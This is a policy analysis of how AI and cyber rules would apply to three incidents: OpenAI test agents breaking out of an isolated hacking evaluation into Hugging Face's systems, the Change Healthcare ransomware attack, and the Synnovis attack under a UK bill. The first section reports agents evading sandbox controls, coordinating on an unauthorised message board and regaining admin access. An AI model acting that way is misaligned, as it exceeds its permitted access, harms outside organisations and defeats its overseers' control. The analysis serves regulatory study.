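OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran them in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began getting around those controls on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems.

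The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets.

Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, Fortune (2026) reported in July, but there were many agents to keep trying. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to a later Fortune article (2026). OpenAI itself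 is the main source for the warnings before that week and the delay after it.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own monitoring. It told law enforcement and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, one of the two open-weight models in the British study of hacking skills.

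OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

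### Which models took part

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it described the second model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference matters legally because a pre-release model, unlike a permanent prototype, is on its way to the market.

The technical report attributes most of the intrusion to the prototype, which only a few OpenAI staff had used. The prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was almost certainly above the European compute threshold and probably above the American one. If the AI Act did not apply to it, that was almost certainly for a reason other than compute.

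GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part in the intrusion. One agent using it ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and others copied small amounts of private data. By August OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6, though the agents in the test had fewer safeguards than the versions sold to customers.

### When a model is on the market

Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a provider's duties for a general-purpose model begin when the provider places it on the market. The recital excludes models used before then solely for research, development and prototyping. The duties also don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Article 2 separately exempts models developed and used only for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a model or system goes on the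 market or into service.

Read literally, these provisions would let a company use a very capable model internally for years without taking on any of the Act's duties. Andrš argued in Lawfare in September that companies can't rely on that reading. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the model evaluator Apollo Research, works through the argument in detail.

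It starts from the Act's separate rules for AI systems, meaning models combined with other software. The Act covers a system once its provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. A model needs tools and permissions to do useful work, so a company using one internally will normally build it into a system. Under another sentence of recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. A company could therefore trigger the duties just by using its own model internally.

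Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on a far more capable general-purpose model. The period before release can also be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release.

The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines give the argument some support. They count a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU.

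The decisive step is weak because it depends on a recital. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't create a duty by itself. For general-purpose models, the article on the Act's scope mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo accepts that the question is open.

### Applying the argument to the incident

The research prototype is a harder case than a model that a company uses for everyday work. OpenAI had built it into a system, since the agents had tools and a computing environment. But the agents were taking a test, and Pistillo's reading excludes testing before internal deployment. For the argument to succeed, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI's researchers had already put the prototype into service by using it in their work. It might also have to show that some of this use took place in the EU.

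Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, because it requires science to be the "sole purpose" for which a company develops and uses the model. OpenAI trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. If the company wanted those skills for later products, science was probably not its only purpose, so the exemption may not apply.

The Commission could also argue that the incident affected people's rights, because the agents used Hugging Face users' credentials and copied private data. The prototype would then fall outside the exception for purely internal processes. But this argument would work badly as a general test. Nobody intended the agents to affect outsiders, so OpenAI would have learned only after the intrusion that it should have assessed the model's risks beforehand.

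The case is much simpler for GPT-5.6 Sol. The provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, including during development before release. Running the model with fewer safeguards in an internal test doesn't make it a different model. It remains unclear when GPT-5.6 reached the European market, because only a few American companies seemed to have it in late June. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU. Since the duties also cover development, a later European launch wouldn't necessarily exempt the July tests from them.

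The guidelines could also cover the prototype. They treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If OpenAI made the prototype from the same run as GPT-5.6 Sol, the two would count as one model, even though OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. Their similar scale doesn't establish that they shared a run, but the Commission could ask OpenAI whether they did.

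Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, although future incidents may not be covered by the duty. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. According to Euronext, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had similar incidents, both informed them before going public.

### Where the failure lay

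The Act's strictest duties therefore probably applied to at least one of the models, and the regulator learned of the incident promptly. A lower compute threshold would have changed nothing. The clearest failures were OpenAI's, and its technical report describes several missed chances to stop the agents.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the response team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a software service in the research environment. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the problems it had found and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again. The people in charge of incident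 response hadn't understood how much the agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

A regulator might have helped before July, for example by asking how OpenAI isolated its most dangerous tests. But the Commission couldn't enforce the duties until 2 August, almost three weeks after the intrusion ended.

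The next incident may not involve a released model. On 19 July, agents using another internal model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. The model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned model, but had different post-training, and OpenAI didn't intend to release it. The technical report treats this activity as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If agents like these had attacked an outside company, the Commission could not have based a case on a commercial model, and its case would have depended largely on whether the internal model shared its pre-training with Astra.

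### Internal use under California's law

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by training compute, so a model can qualify even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of these risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

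OpenAI is a large developer, so these duties covered the prototype if its training took more than 10^26 operations. But the duties are fairly light, because the company largely writes its own framework and the law covers only catastrophic risks. The law also doesn't define internal use. OpenAI could argue that testing a model isn't using it, although that would be an odd reading of a clause about models that get around oversight.

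SB 53 is weaker on reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026) say in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the intrusion. Because the intrusion caused no injuries or catastrophic damage, it could count as a reportable incident only under the part of the law's definition that covers models deceiving their developers.

That part excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym tested hacking, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. Whether the agents deceived OpenAI is less clear, because they may just have used every means they could find to solve the task. The message board, which OpenAI described only after Arnold and Llerena wrote, shows that the agents coordinated without permission, but it doesn't clearly show that they tried to mislead anyone. Arnold and Llerena think a material increase in catastrophic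 risk would be the hardest thing to show, since the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt. One could reply that a real break-in by unsupervised agents is good evidence of greater risk, but a company that preferred not to report could defend Arnold and Llerena's reading.

California's law clearly covers unreleased models, but the state might not have heard about the Hugging Face intrusion. The EU did hear about it, though it may have no power over the model mainly responsible. Arnold and Llerena want the law to give governments more information about unreleased models, because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

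If the law extended to internal tests, a company might run fewer dangerous-capability tests to avoid the legal duties each one created. Arnold and Llerena recognise a similar danger when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment that has no minimum standard, because the company can avoid reporting by assessing less. They propose setting minimum requirements. That seems better than exempting tests altogether, since the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test.

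### The Commission's requests for information

The Commission's first formal step under its new powers covered more than the July incidents. In August it sent questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission didn't name the companies, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026).

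In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered about their incidents were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In Anthropic's case, Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained access to the systems of three organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers immediately disputed whether the Act covered such tests. According to Uuk, the Commission sent further questions in November, including some about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

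Both companies have replied, but as of 6 December the Commission was still assessing their answers, according to a spokesperson cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption.

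In OpenAI's case, the Commission could concentrate on GPT-5.6 Sol and avoid the dispute over unreleased models. That case would be easier to win, but it would leave other developers unsure whether the Act covers their internal prototypes. A case about the prototype could settle the question, but probably only after years in the EU's courts.

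## Change Healthcare and the American lists of critical infrastructure

On 21 February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that passes medical bills between American healthcare providers and insurers. Payments to hospitals, doctors and pharmacies across the country stopped or slowed for weeks. The government's cybersecurity agency had spent years compiling a list of companies whose failure could do this kind of damage, and Change was not on it. AI regulators have little experience with designation, and this case shows how it can fail when officials don't know which companies others depend on.

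### Sectors and individual organisations

The US government identifies critical infrastructure at two levels. The broader level consists of 16 sectors, such as energy, water and healthcare. A federal department or agency takes the lead for each, a role that Congress wrote into law in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Section 9002 NDAA Report* (2023).

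The Department of Health and Human Services is the lead agency for healthcare, a sector that makes up more than 17 percent of the American economy. *Healthcare Cybersecurity Needs a Check Up* (Sugden and Fixler, 2024) explains that the department helps companies prepare for attacks and coordinates the response with the cybersecurity agency. The office in charge of this work isn't a regulator, and in 2023 it had only $708,000 for cybersecurity.

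Belonging to a critical infrastructure sector creates few duties by itself, which also matters for proposals to designate AI as critical infrastructure. The sectors are too broad to show where the greatest danger lies, since healthcare includes both village clinics and national insurers. The government has therefore also tried to single out individual organisations.

### The section 9 list

President Obama's Executive Order 13636 of 2013 created the older of the two lists. Section 9 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably have "catastrophic regional or national effects" on public health or safety, the economy or national security. The secretary had to apply consistent, objective criteria, consult the lead agencies and update the list every year. The department notifies the owners confidentially, and they can request reconsideration.

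The order also barred the secretary from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. An operating system, for example, could not go on the list, no matter how many hospitals used it. The exclusion might have covered the software Change sold to medical practices, which looks like a commercial product, but it doesn't mention services for businesses, such as passing claims to insurers. The department could probably have listed Change's claims business.

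Being on the list didn't oblige a company to improve its security. The order set up a voluntary cybersecurity programme, and the lead agencies had to report each year on how much the listed companies participated.

In its 2022 report *Building Resilience and Reducing Systemic Risk to Critical Infrastructure*, an outside panel criticised the section 9 process and advised the government to replace it. The panel, the Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, addressed the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that coordinates infrastructure protection.

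### Systemically important entities

CISA was already working on another list of "systemically important entities". The idea came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to advise on cyber policy. A bill on the subject failed in 2022 after major banking groups opposed it, according to Federal News Network's *CISA establishing ‘systemically important entities’ office*. CISA went ahead without it and received $1.8 million for an office to work with the companies. In March 2023 its director, Jen Easterly, said the agency would identify the first entities by the end of September.

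The advisory committee proposed starting with the functions the country depends on. CISA had identified 55 of these "national critical functions", including providing medical care. Under the committee's definition, an entity is systemically important if it is primarily responsible for operating such a function and its disruption would endanger the whole function.

This approach could in principle find companies that a search by sector would miss, because a hospital's work may depend on firms that provide no care. But the committee advised CISA to identify the main operators before considering their vendors, and it gave detailed analysis of sub-functions a lower priority. That was a sensible way for a small office to begin, but it would have delayed consideration of a payment intermediary like Change.

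In April 2024, two months after the attack, President Biden signed a memorandum that gave the list a firmer basis. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, the new definition covers infrastructure whose disruption could cause "nationally significant and cascading" harm to security, the economy or public health. This definition fits intermediaries better because it is based on the consequences of failure and doesn't require primary responsibility for a function.

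The memorandum still used the list to set priorities for federal work. The advisory committee had wanted listed companies to join sector councils and share information, but also wanted existing regulators to stay in charge and opposed duplicate rules. Several of its contributors came from companies that might have faced those rules, including JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard.

### What a claims clearinghouse does

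Change is a claims clearinghouse, an intermediary between those who provide medical care and those who pay for it. The Office of Financial Research (2024), which studies threats to the financial system for the US Treasury, describes how this works. Before treating a patient, a doctor's office asks the clearinghouse whether the patient's insurance covers the treatment, and the clearinghouse gets an answer from the insurer. After the treatment, the office submits a claim, which the clearinghouse checks and forwards. If the insurer approves the claim, the payment also goes through the clearinghouse.

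The arrangement saves a lot of work. If 1,000 medical practices each dealt directly with 50 insurers, they would need 50,000 connections. With one clearinghouse in the middle, they need only 1,050. But all the connections depend on the same company, which becomes more useful to new customers as it gains more of them.

Change was the largest medical clearinghouse in the country. According to the Office of Financial Research, about 189,000 medical providers used its software and services. It handled one in three patient records and $2 trillion in claims a year, about 44 percent of the money expected to flow through American healthcare in 2024.

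Change had said that the healthcare system "would not work without Change Healthcare". The Justice Department quoted this in a court filing, apparently when it tried in 2022 to stop UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest healthcare company, from buying Change. If so, one federal department had good evidence of Change's importance two years before the attack.

### The attack and its costs

A Russian-linked group called ALPHV, or BlackCat, got into Change's network through a customer portal that lacked multifactor authentication, one of the simplest defences against stolen passwords. The group used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that the attackers can demand payment to restore it. Change took its systems offline to limit the damage. It hadn't properly isolated its backups from the rest of the network, so the attack affected them too.

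Change disconnected more than 100 technology platforms. UnitedHealth estimated that over 90 percent of the country's 70,000 pharmacies had to change how they processed electronic claims, according to three U.S. senators' *Letter to CISA on Change Healthcare ransomware attack* (2024). The attackers received a $22 million ransom, but in April a second group began leaking patient records and demanded more money. The breach exposed the data of 190 million people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 year later* (2025).

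In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94 percent of hospitals reported financial effects, and more than half called them significant or serious. Some patients went without medicines or paid for them out of pocket. Sugden and Fixler describe a nursing home that closed after it couldn't pay its staff. Core systems were running again by late March, but Change was still restoring some services at the end of August.

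The federal government advanced $3.2 billion to hospitals and other providers, and UnitedHealth lent them $6.5 billion. The Office of Financial Research compares the combined $9.7 billion with the roughly $375 billion in claims that Change normally processed in a quarter:

9.7 / 375 ≈ 2.6 percent

The quarterly figure doesn't match the office's annual figure of $2 trillion, which works out to $500 billion a quarter and would make the share about 1.9 percent. Neither percentage measures how much of the shortfall the support covered, because some claims still got through by other routes. Hospital revenue in the first quarter of 2024 was about 17 percent below projections, so most of the expected money arrived. The office still thinks the help was probably inadequate, especially for small providers. Larger hospitals usually have enough cash for four to ten months, but many medical practices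 have far less. In another survey, 55 percent of doctors had used their own money to cover their practice's expenses.

UnitedHealth was in much less trouble than its customers. The credit-rating agency S&P didn't expect the attack to materially affect the company's rating. A regulator who judged Change's importance by what a failure would cost its owner would therefore have greatly underestimated the danger.

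### Whether Change was on a federal list

Three weeks after the attack, Easterly said at an event at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute, that she had gone back to check CISA's list. It had fewer than 500 names, and "Change was not part of that" (transcript in FDD's *Fortifying Cyber-Physical Resilience*, 2024). She said that a company as large as Change's parent, UnitedHealth, was an obvious candidate, but didn't make clear whether UnitedHealth was on the list.

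Sugden and Fixler also write that Change was missing from the list, but they cite Easterly's remarks, so this isn't independent confirmation. No public statement seems to show whether Change was on the confidential section 9 list, so it would be wrong to conclude that Change was on no federal list.

As a clearinghouse, Change was regulated under HIPAA, the main health-privacy law, which required it to protect patient data. But the government had no rule based on the disruption that Change's failure would cause.

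A place on CISA's list might not have prevented the attack, because it wouldn't have required Change to use multifactor authentication. Easterly herself argued that voluntary commitments weren't enough and that Congress should consider minimum standards (McLaughlin, 2024, *Experts examine how hackers took down a top digital health care payment*).

Listing could have done more for the response. According to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* (2025), government health agencies weren't familiar with the huge range of Change's services, and some had limited authority to help providers quickly. The association represents hospitals that wanted more help, but Easterly also conceded that some companies were much more critical than CISA had expected. If officials had studied Change beforehand, they could have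 worked out which providers would run short of money and prepared emergency payments.

### Why size was a poor guide

A test based on the parent company's revenue would easily have covered Change, which was not a small company, but it would also have covered every other large company. It wouldn't have identified which of UnitedHealth's many businesses the rest of healthcare couldn't do without, and it would have missed a smaller independent firm in the same position.

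Change mattered so much because of its position between providers and insurers, and its contracts strengthened that position. More than a third of its clients had agreements that required them to use only Change, according to the Office of Financial Research. Some insurers accepted electronic claims only through Change and had no backup.

These contracts affected companies that had never dealt with Change. Suppose a hospital uses a rival clearinghouse, but one of its patients has an insurer that accepts claims only through Change. The rival can't connect to the insurer directly, so when Change is down, the hospital's claim is stuck even though its own clearinghouse is working. Change waived the exclusivity clauses after the attack, possibly under pressure from insurance regulators, but moving to a new clearinghouse takes time and money.

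Counting customers would have been a better test than revenue, but it would have missed whether those customers had an alternative. If two clearinghouses have the same number of customers, the one whose customers can readily switch is much less dangerous if it fails. The European directive on critical infrastructure takes such alternatives into account, but the user numbers in the AI Act's designation criteria don't show whether people could switch to another model.

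The same problem exists in finance. The Office of Financial Research names ICBC Financial Services, EquiLend and Ongoing Operations as companies that attackers had recently forced offline. Their customers lost important services for days or weeks, and each attack showed that the company was more critical than people had realized. Josh Corman, who led federal work on cyber threats to healthcare during the pandemic, told McLaughlin that experts had argued at length about strengthening healthcare but had given very little attention to payment platforms.

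To find such companies in advance, CISA had begun dividing its 55 functions into smaller ones. It split the function of providing healthcare into 134 sub-functions, including healthcare payments, where Easterly thought Change would fit. But she warned that looking for the companies behind every sub-function could expand the list from under 500 to several thousand, too many for CISA to give close attention.

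The government could avoid this problem by mapping the dependencies first and choosing the companies afterwards. Presidential science advisers proposed a "national critical infrastructure observatory", a regularly updated model of American infrastructure that officials could search for companies on which many others depend. Phil Venables, a Google security executive who helped lead the work, said that foreign adversaries probably had a better map than the government did, but acknowledged that the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. His co-leader, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, suggested starting with a simpler question, such as what would happen one or two steps away if a billing system failed, which would probably have led officials to Change Healthcare.

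### The incident-reporting rule

CISA soon had a chance to apply the lesson in a rule requiring critical-infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents. A 2022 law required the rule, and CISA published its proposal in April 2024, while Change was still restoring its services. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that the rule could cover more than 316,000 organisations, according to Healthcare Dive.

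An organisation in one of the 16 sectors would have to report if it was large enough or met a criterion written for its sector. The size test used the Small Business Administration's limits on revenue or staff, which differ by industry. The healthcare criteria covered, among others, hospitals with at least 100 beds and small rural hospitals with "critical access" status. CISA decided not to write criteria for insurers, laboratories or health IT companies. It argued the size test would catch enough insurers and laboratories. It said health IT companies mostly had data breaches, which weren't the rule's main concern and which other health rules already required them to report.

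CISA based its reasoning about health IT on the most common incidents, although rare ones can do far more damage. The attack on Change Healthcare was a data breach, but it also cut off payments across the country.

Industry groups objected. In comments submitted on 3 July, CHIME (2024), an association of healthcare technology executives, said it was unclear whether the rule would have covered Change. The company fell under none of the healthcare criteria and might not have met the size test. The American Hospital Association also thought it made no sense to leave out companies whose failure could affect the whole sector.

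CHIME's doubt seems exaggerated in Change's case, because the Small Business Administration normally counts a company together with its parent, and UnitedHealth is far above any limit for a small business. The objection is stronger for independent vendors. A small software company that hundreds of hospitals relied on might not have to report an attack, even though a rural hospital with 25 beds would.

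Covering such vendors would add relatively little work, because a company has to report only when it has a serious incident. But many commenters asked CISA to narrow the scope and lighten the burden.

CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for a final rule and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*), and until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. It therefore isn't known whether the final version will include health IT companies. A British bill introduced in 2025, by contrast, would let regulators designate individual suppliers as critical.

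### The lists in 2026

Work on the list of systemically important entities continued for a while after the attack. In June 2024 the Secretary of Homeland Security cited the attack in a memo that again called for identifying such entities, according to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024). The lead agencies had until the end of October to send CISA draft plans for their sectors. Executive Gov's *CISA Working to Identify Systemically Important Entities* explains that CISA would use these plans to assess risks across sectors and then develop the list. So the quality of the list depended partly on the lead agencies, including the poorly funded health office.

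In 2025 the Trump administration ended the legal framework under which companies and the government discussed infrastructure risks in confidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Experts and infrastructure operators objected, and the Department of Homeland Security proposed a replacement in July 2026 (Geller, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, 2026). Confidentiality matters here because a company may not want competitors or attackers to know how many others depend on it.

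By November 2026, CISA had chosen about 100 vital companies for talks on improving their security, according to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026). It is unclear whether the government still maintains either of the older lists or used them to choose these companies. A group of 100 is easier to work with than one of 500, but it is more likely to leave out little-known intermediaries unless CISA deliberately looks for them.

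## Synnovis, Jaguar Land Rover and the suppliers outside British cyber rules

Unlike the American lists, British law already imposes security duties on many operators of critical infrastructure, but it covers few of the companies those operators depend on. In June 2024 criminals attacked one of these suppliers, the pathology company Synnovis, and London hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments. A bill that was close to becoming law in early December 2026 would let regulators bring such suppliers under the rules. The bill probably wouldn't reach the car maker Jaguar Land Rover, although an attack there in 2025 cost the British economy far more than the one on Synnovis.

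### Who the 2018 Regulations cover

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply to operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Most of these sectors have thresholds. For example, the Regulations cover a water company if it supplies at least 200,000 people and an airport if it has more than 10 million passengers a year. In England they cover NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, whatever their size. A regulator can also designate an operator below a threshold if an incident there could cause serious disruption, but only if the operator provides one of the listed services.

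The Regulations also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services, except those run by small companies. All organisations covered must manage risks to the computer systems behind their services and report serious incidents.

Synnovis was a partnership between the diagnostics company Synlab and two NHS trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital. It carried out blood tests and other laboratory work for the trusts. The trusts were operators of essential services, but Synnovis was only their supplier. If the trusts had run the laboratories themselves, the Regulations would have applied directly to the laboratories' computers. Instead, the trusts had to manage the risk that their supplier might fail, and the regulator had no power under the Regulations to make Synnovis improve its security. A separate law, concerned mainly with privacy, did require Synnovis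 to protect patient data, as Change Healthcare had to in the United States.

### The attack on Synnovis

On 3 June 2024 the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis with ransomware. Synnovis's laboratories lost most of their ability to process tests and send results electronically, so the hospitals had to limit blood tests to the most urgent cases. The hospitals also couldn't match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they used more type O blood, which is safe for most patients, and the NHS appealed for donors.

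The two trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures because of the attack, according to NHS England. Ben Spencer, the Conservative technology spokesman, told a parliamentary committee that the attack had caused at least two cases of serious harm to patients and losses of more than £30 million (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 12*, 2026).

Spencer also attributed one patient's death to the long wait for blood test results. King's College Hospital had been more cautious when it confirmed the death in June 2025. Its investigation found that the wait, which the attack had caused, was one of several contributing factors. The hospital didn't say that the patient would otherwise have survived.

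### The power to designate critical suppliers

The government's main answer to cases like this is in clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let regulators designate a "critical supplier". UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the text as introduced, sets five conditions, and a supplier must meet all of them:

1. It supplies goods or services directly to an operator of essential services, or to a digital or managed service provider that the Regulations cover.
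2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential, digital or managed service.
4. That disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in at least part of the United Kingdom.
5. The Regulations don't already cover it for the same service.

A managed service provider looks after other organisations' computer systems on a continuing basis and has access to them. The bill would bring large and medium-sized providers under the Regulations automatically. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers of any size, including a company with ten employees, whether based in the UK or abroad.

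For the third condition, regulators must consider whether the customer could get the same goods or services elsewhere. For the fourth, they must consider the nature, scale and duration of the disruption. They must also consider whether the customer's own duties, or another regulator, could deal with the risk well enough without a designation. Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the clause, called the result "a very high bar indeed" and expected few designations.

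Synnovis would probably have met the conditions. It supplied the two trusts directly, its laboratories depended on computers, and other laboratories could take over only part of the work at short notice. The disruption affected only part of the country, but the bill covers regional disruption too. The bill's explanatory notes use a pathology supplier to hospitals as an example, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

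Before designating a supplier, the regulator must give it written reasons and time to respond, and consult other regulators with a connection to it. If the regulator goes ahead, it must send a second notice with its reasons and a starting date. The supplier can appeal. If the supplier later has good reason to think it no longer meets the conditions, it must tell the regulator, which can then revoke the designation. Several regulators can designate the same company, but they must then coordinate their work.

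The bill leaves the security requirements for critical suppliers to secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers would make later under the Act). Narayan expected these to be lighter in most cases than the bill's other security requirements. It is too early to say whether designation would have made the attack on Synnovis less likely, but it would have given a regulator authority over the company before the attack.

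### Finding the suppliers

A regulator can use this power only if it knows which suppliers matter. The American cybersecurity agency didn't know that Change Healthcare mattered. British regulators should find it easier to start identifying such suppliers, because they already supervise the hospitals, power companies and other operators that buy from them. Narayan said regulators would use information from this supervision to find candidates, and that future rules would require organisations to share assessments of their supply-chain risks.

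Spencer objected that clause 12 doesn't require regulators to consult a supplier's customers, who know best whether they could replace that supplier. Regulators may consult anyone they consider appropriate, including customers, but requiring them to consult customers would be safer. A hospital's contracts may show three possible suppliers when only one could start work within a week.

Spencer also argued that the conditions were too loose to exclude anyone, because almost every hospital supplier uses computers and a hospital would soon come to a halt without its cleaners, porters, taxis or temporary doctors. Narayan replied that a supplier must meet all the conditions. The wording supports Narayan more than Spencer allowed, because the disruption must come from an incident affecting the supplier's systems. Cleaners can usually keep working when their employer's computers are down, but a laboratory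 that can't transmit results is of little use to a surgeon. Companies such as patient-transport services are harder to classify because they may depend on software to direct their vehicles.

Spencer wanted numerical thresholds for "significant impact", such as an amount of economic loss or a number of people affected. These would make decisions more predictable, but an economic threshold would have to be very low to cover Synnovis, which lost just over £30 million. That is small for a national emergency, and most of the harm was to patients. A threshold based on the number of patients who relied on its tests would have worked better.

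The government's impact assessment couldn't estimate how many small and medium-sized companies regulators would designate, or what the security measures would cost them. Spencer feared that some companies would stop supplying essential services to avoid designation. That could leave hospitals with fewer suppliers and make the remaining ones more critical.

### Suppliers further down the chain

The most serious limit is the word "directly" in the first condition. If a small software company supplied only Synnovis, and the laboratories couldn't work without it, the company's failure could do as much damage to the hospitals as the failure of Synnovis. But the company wouldn't meet the condition, because it would have no direct contract with a hospital, and designating Synnovis as a critical supplier wouldn't change that. The regulator could act only if the software company also supplied a regulated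 organisation directly or qualified as a managed service provider.

Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, described a similar problem with industrial control equipment. Power stations, railways and water companies often use identical devices from a few manufacturers, so one flaw could affect several sectors at once, even if every operator complied with its duties. The manufacturers often sell through distributors and may not know where their devices end up. Narayan assured her that suppliers of such equipment could be designated if they met the conditions. Manufacturers that sell directly to the operators could be, but apparently not those that sell only through distributors.

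In August 2026 Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing this limit. Their amendments, in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Amendments*, would let regulators designate a supplier that works through intermediaries if the regulated organisation "materially depends" on it. This wording fits the risk better, but it would also give regulators far more companies to consider, and regulators would often have to rely on suppliers to disclose their own suppliers.

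Without such a change, the power would have the same weakness as the European Commission's power to designate AI models, because regulators could use it only within a category the law has already defined.

### The bill in December 2026

The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. The House of Lords then amended it, and the Commons considered the amendments on 24 November. The Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). In early December the two Houses had not yet agreed a final text, so the bill was not law. The conditions for critical suppliers described above come from the bill as introduced.

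The bill would also tighten incident reporting by requiring regulated organisations to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, even if the incident hadn't yet interrupted a service. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would also have to warn customers the incident had probably harmed. Such a warning could matter a great deal to a hospital that needs to find another supplier quickly.

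Data centres would come under the Regulations if their electrical capacity for computing equipment passed a threshold. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom, the communications regulator, also cover smaller data centres whose failure would seriously affect the economy or daily life. Her amendment would combine a threshold with a power to designate those below it, as the AI Act does for models.

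In August, while the bill was in the Lords, the government also sought powers to order companies in critical sectors to stop using a particular technology supplier on national security grounds. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers wouldn't have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. Such an order could block a supplier the government distrusted, but it would do little about weak security at a trusted supplier that customers can't easily drop, such as a hospital's laboratory.

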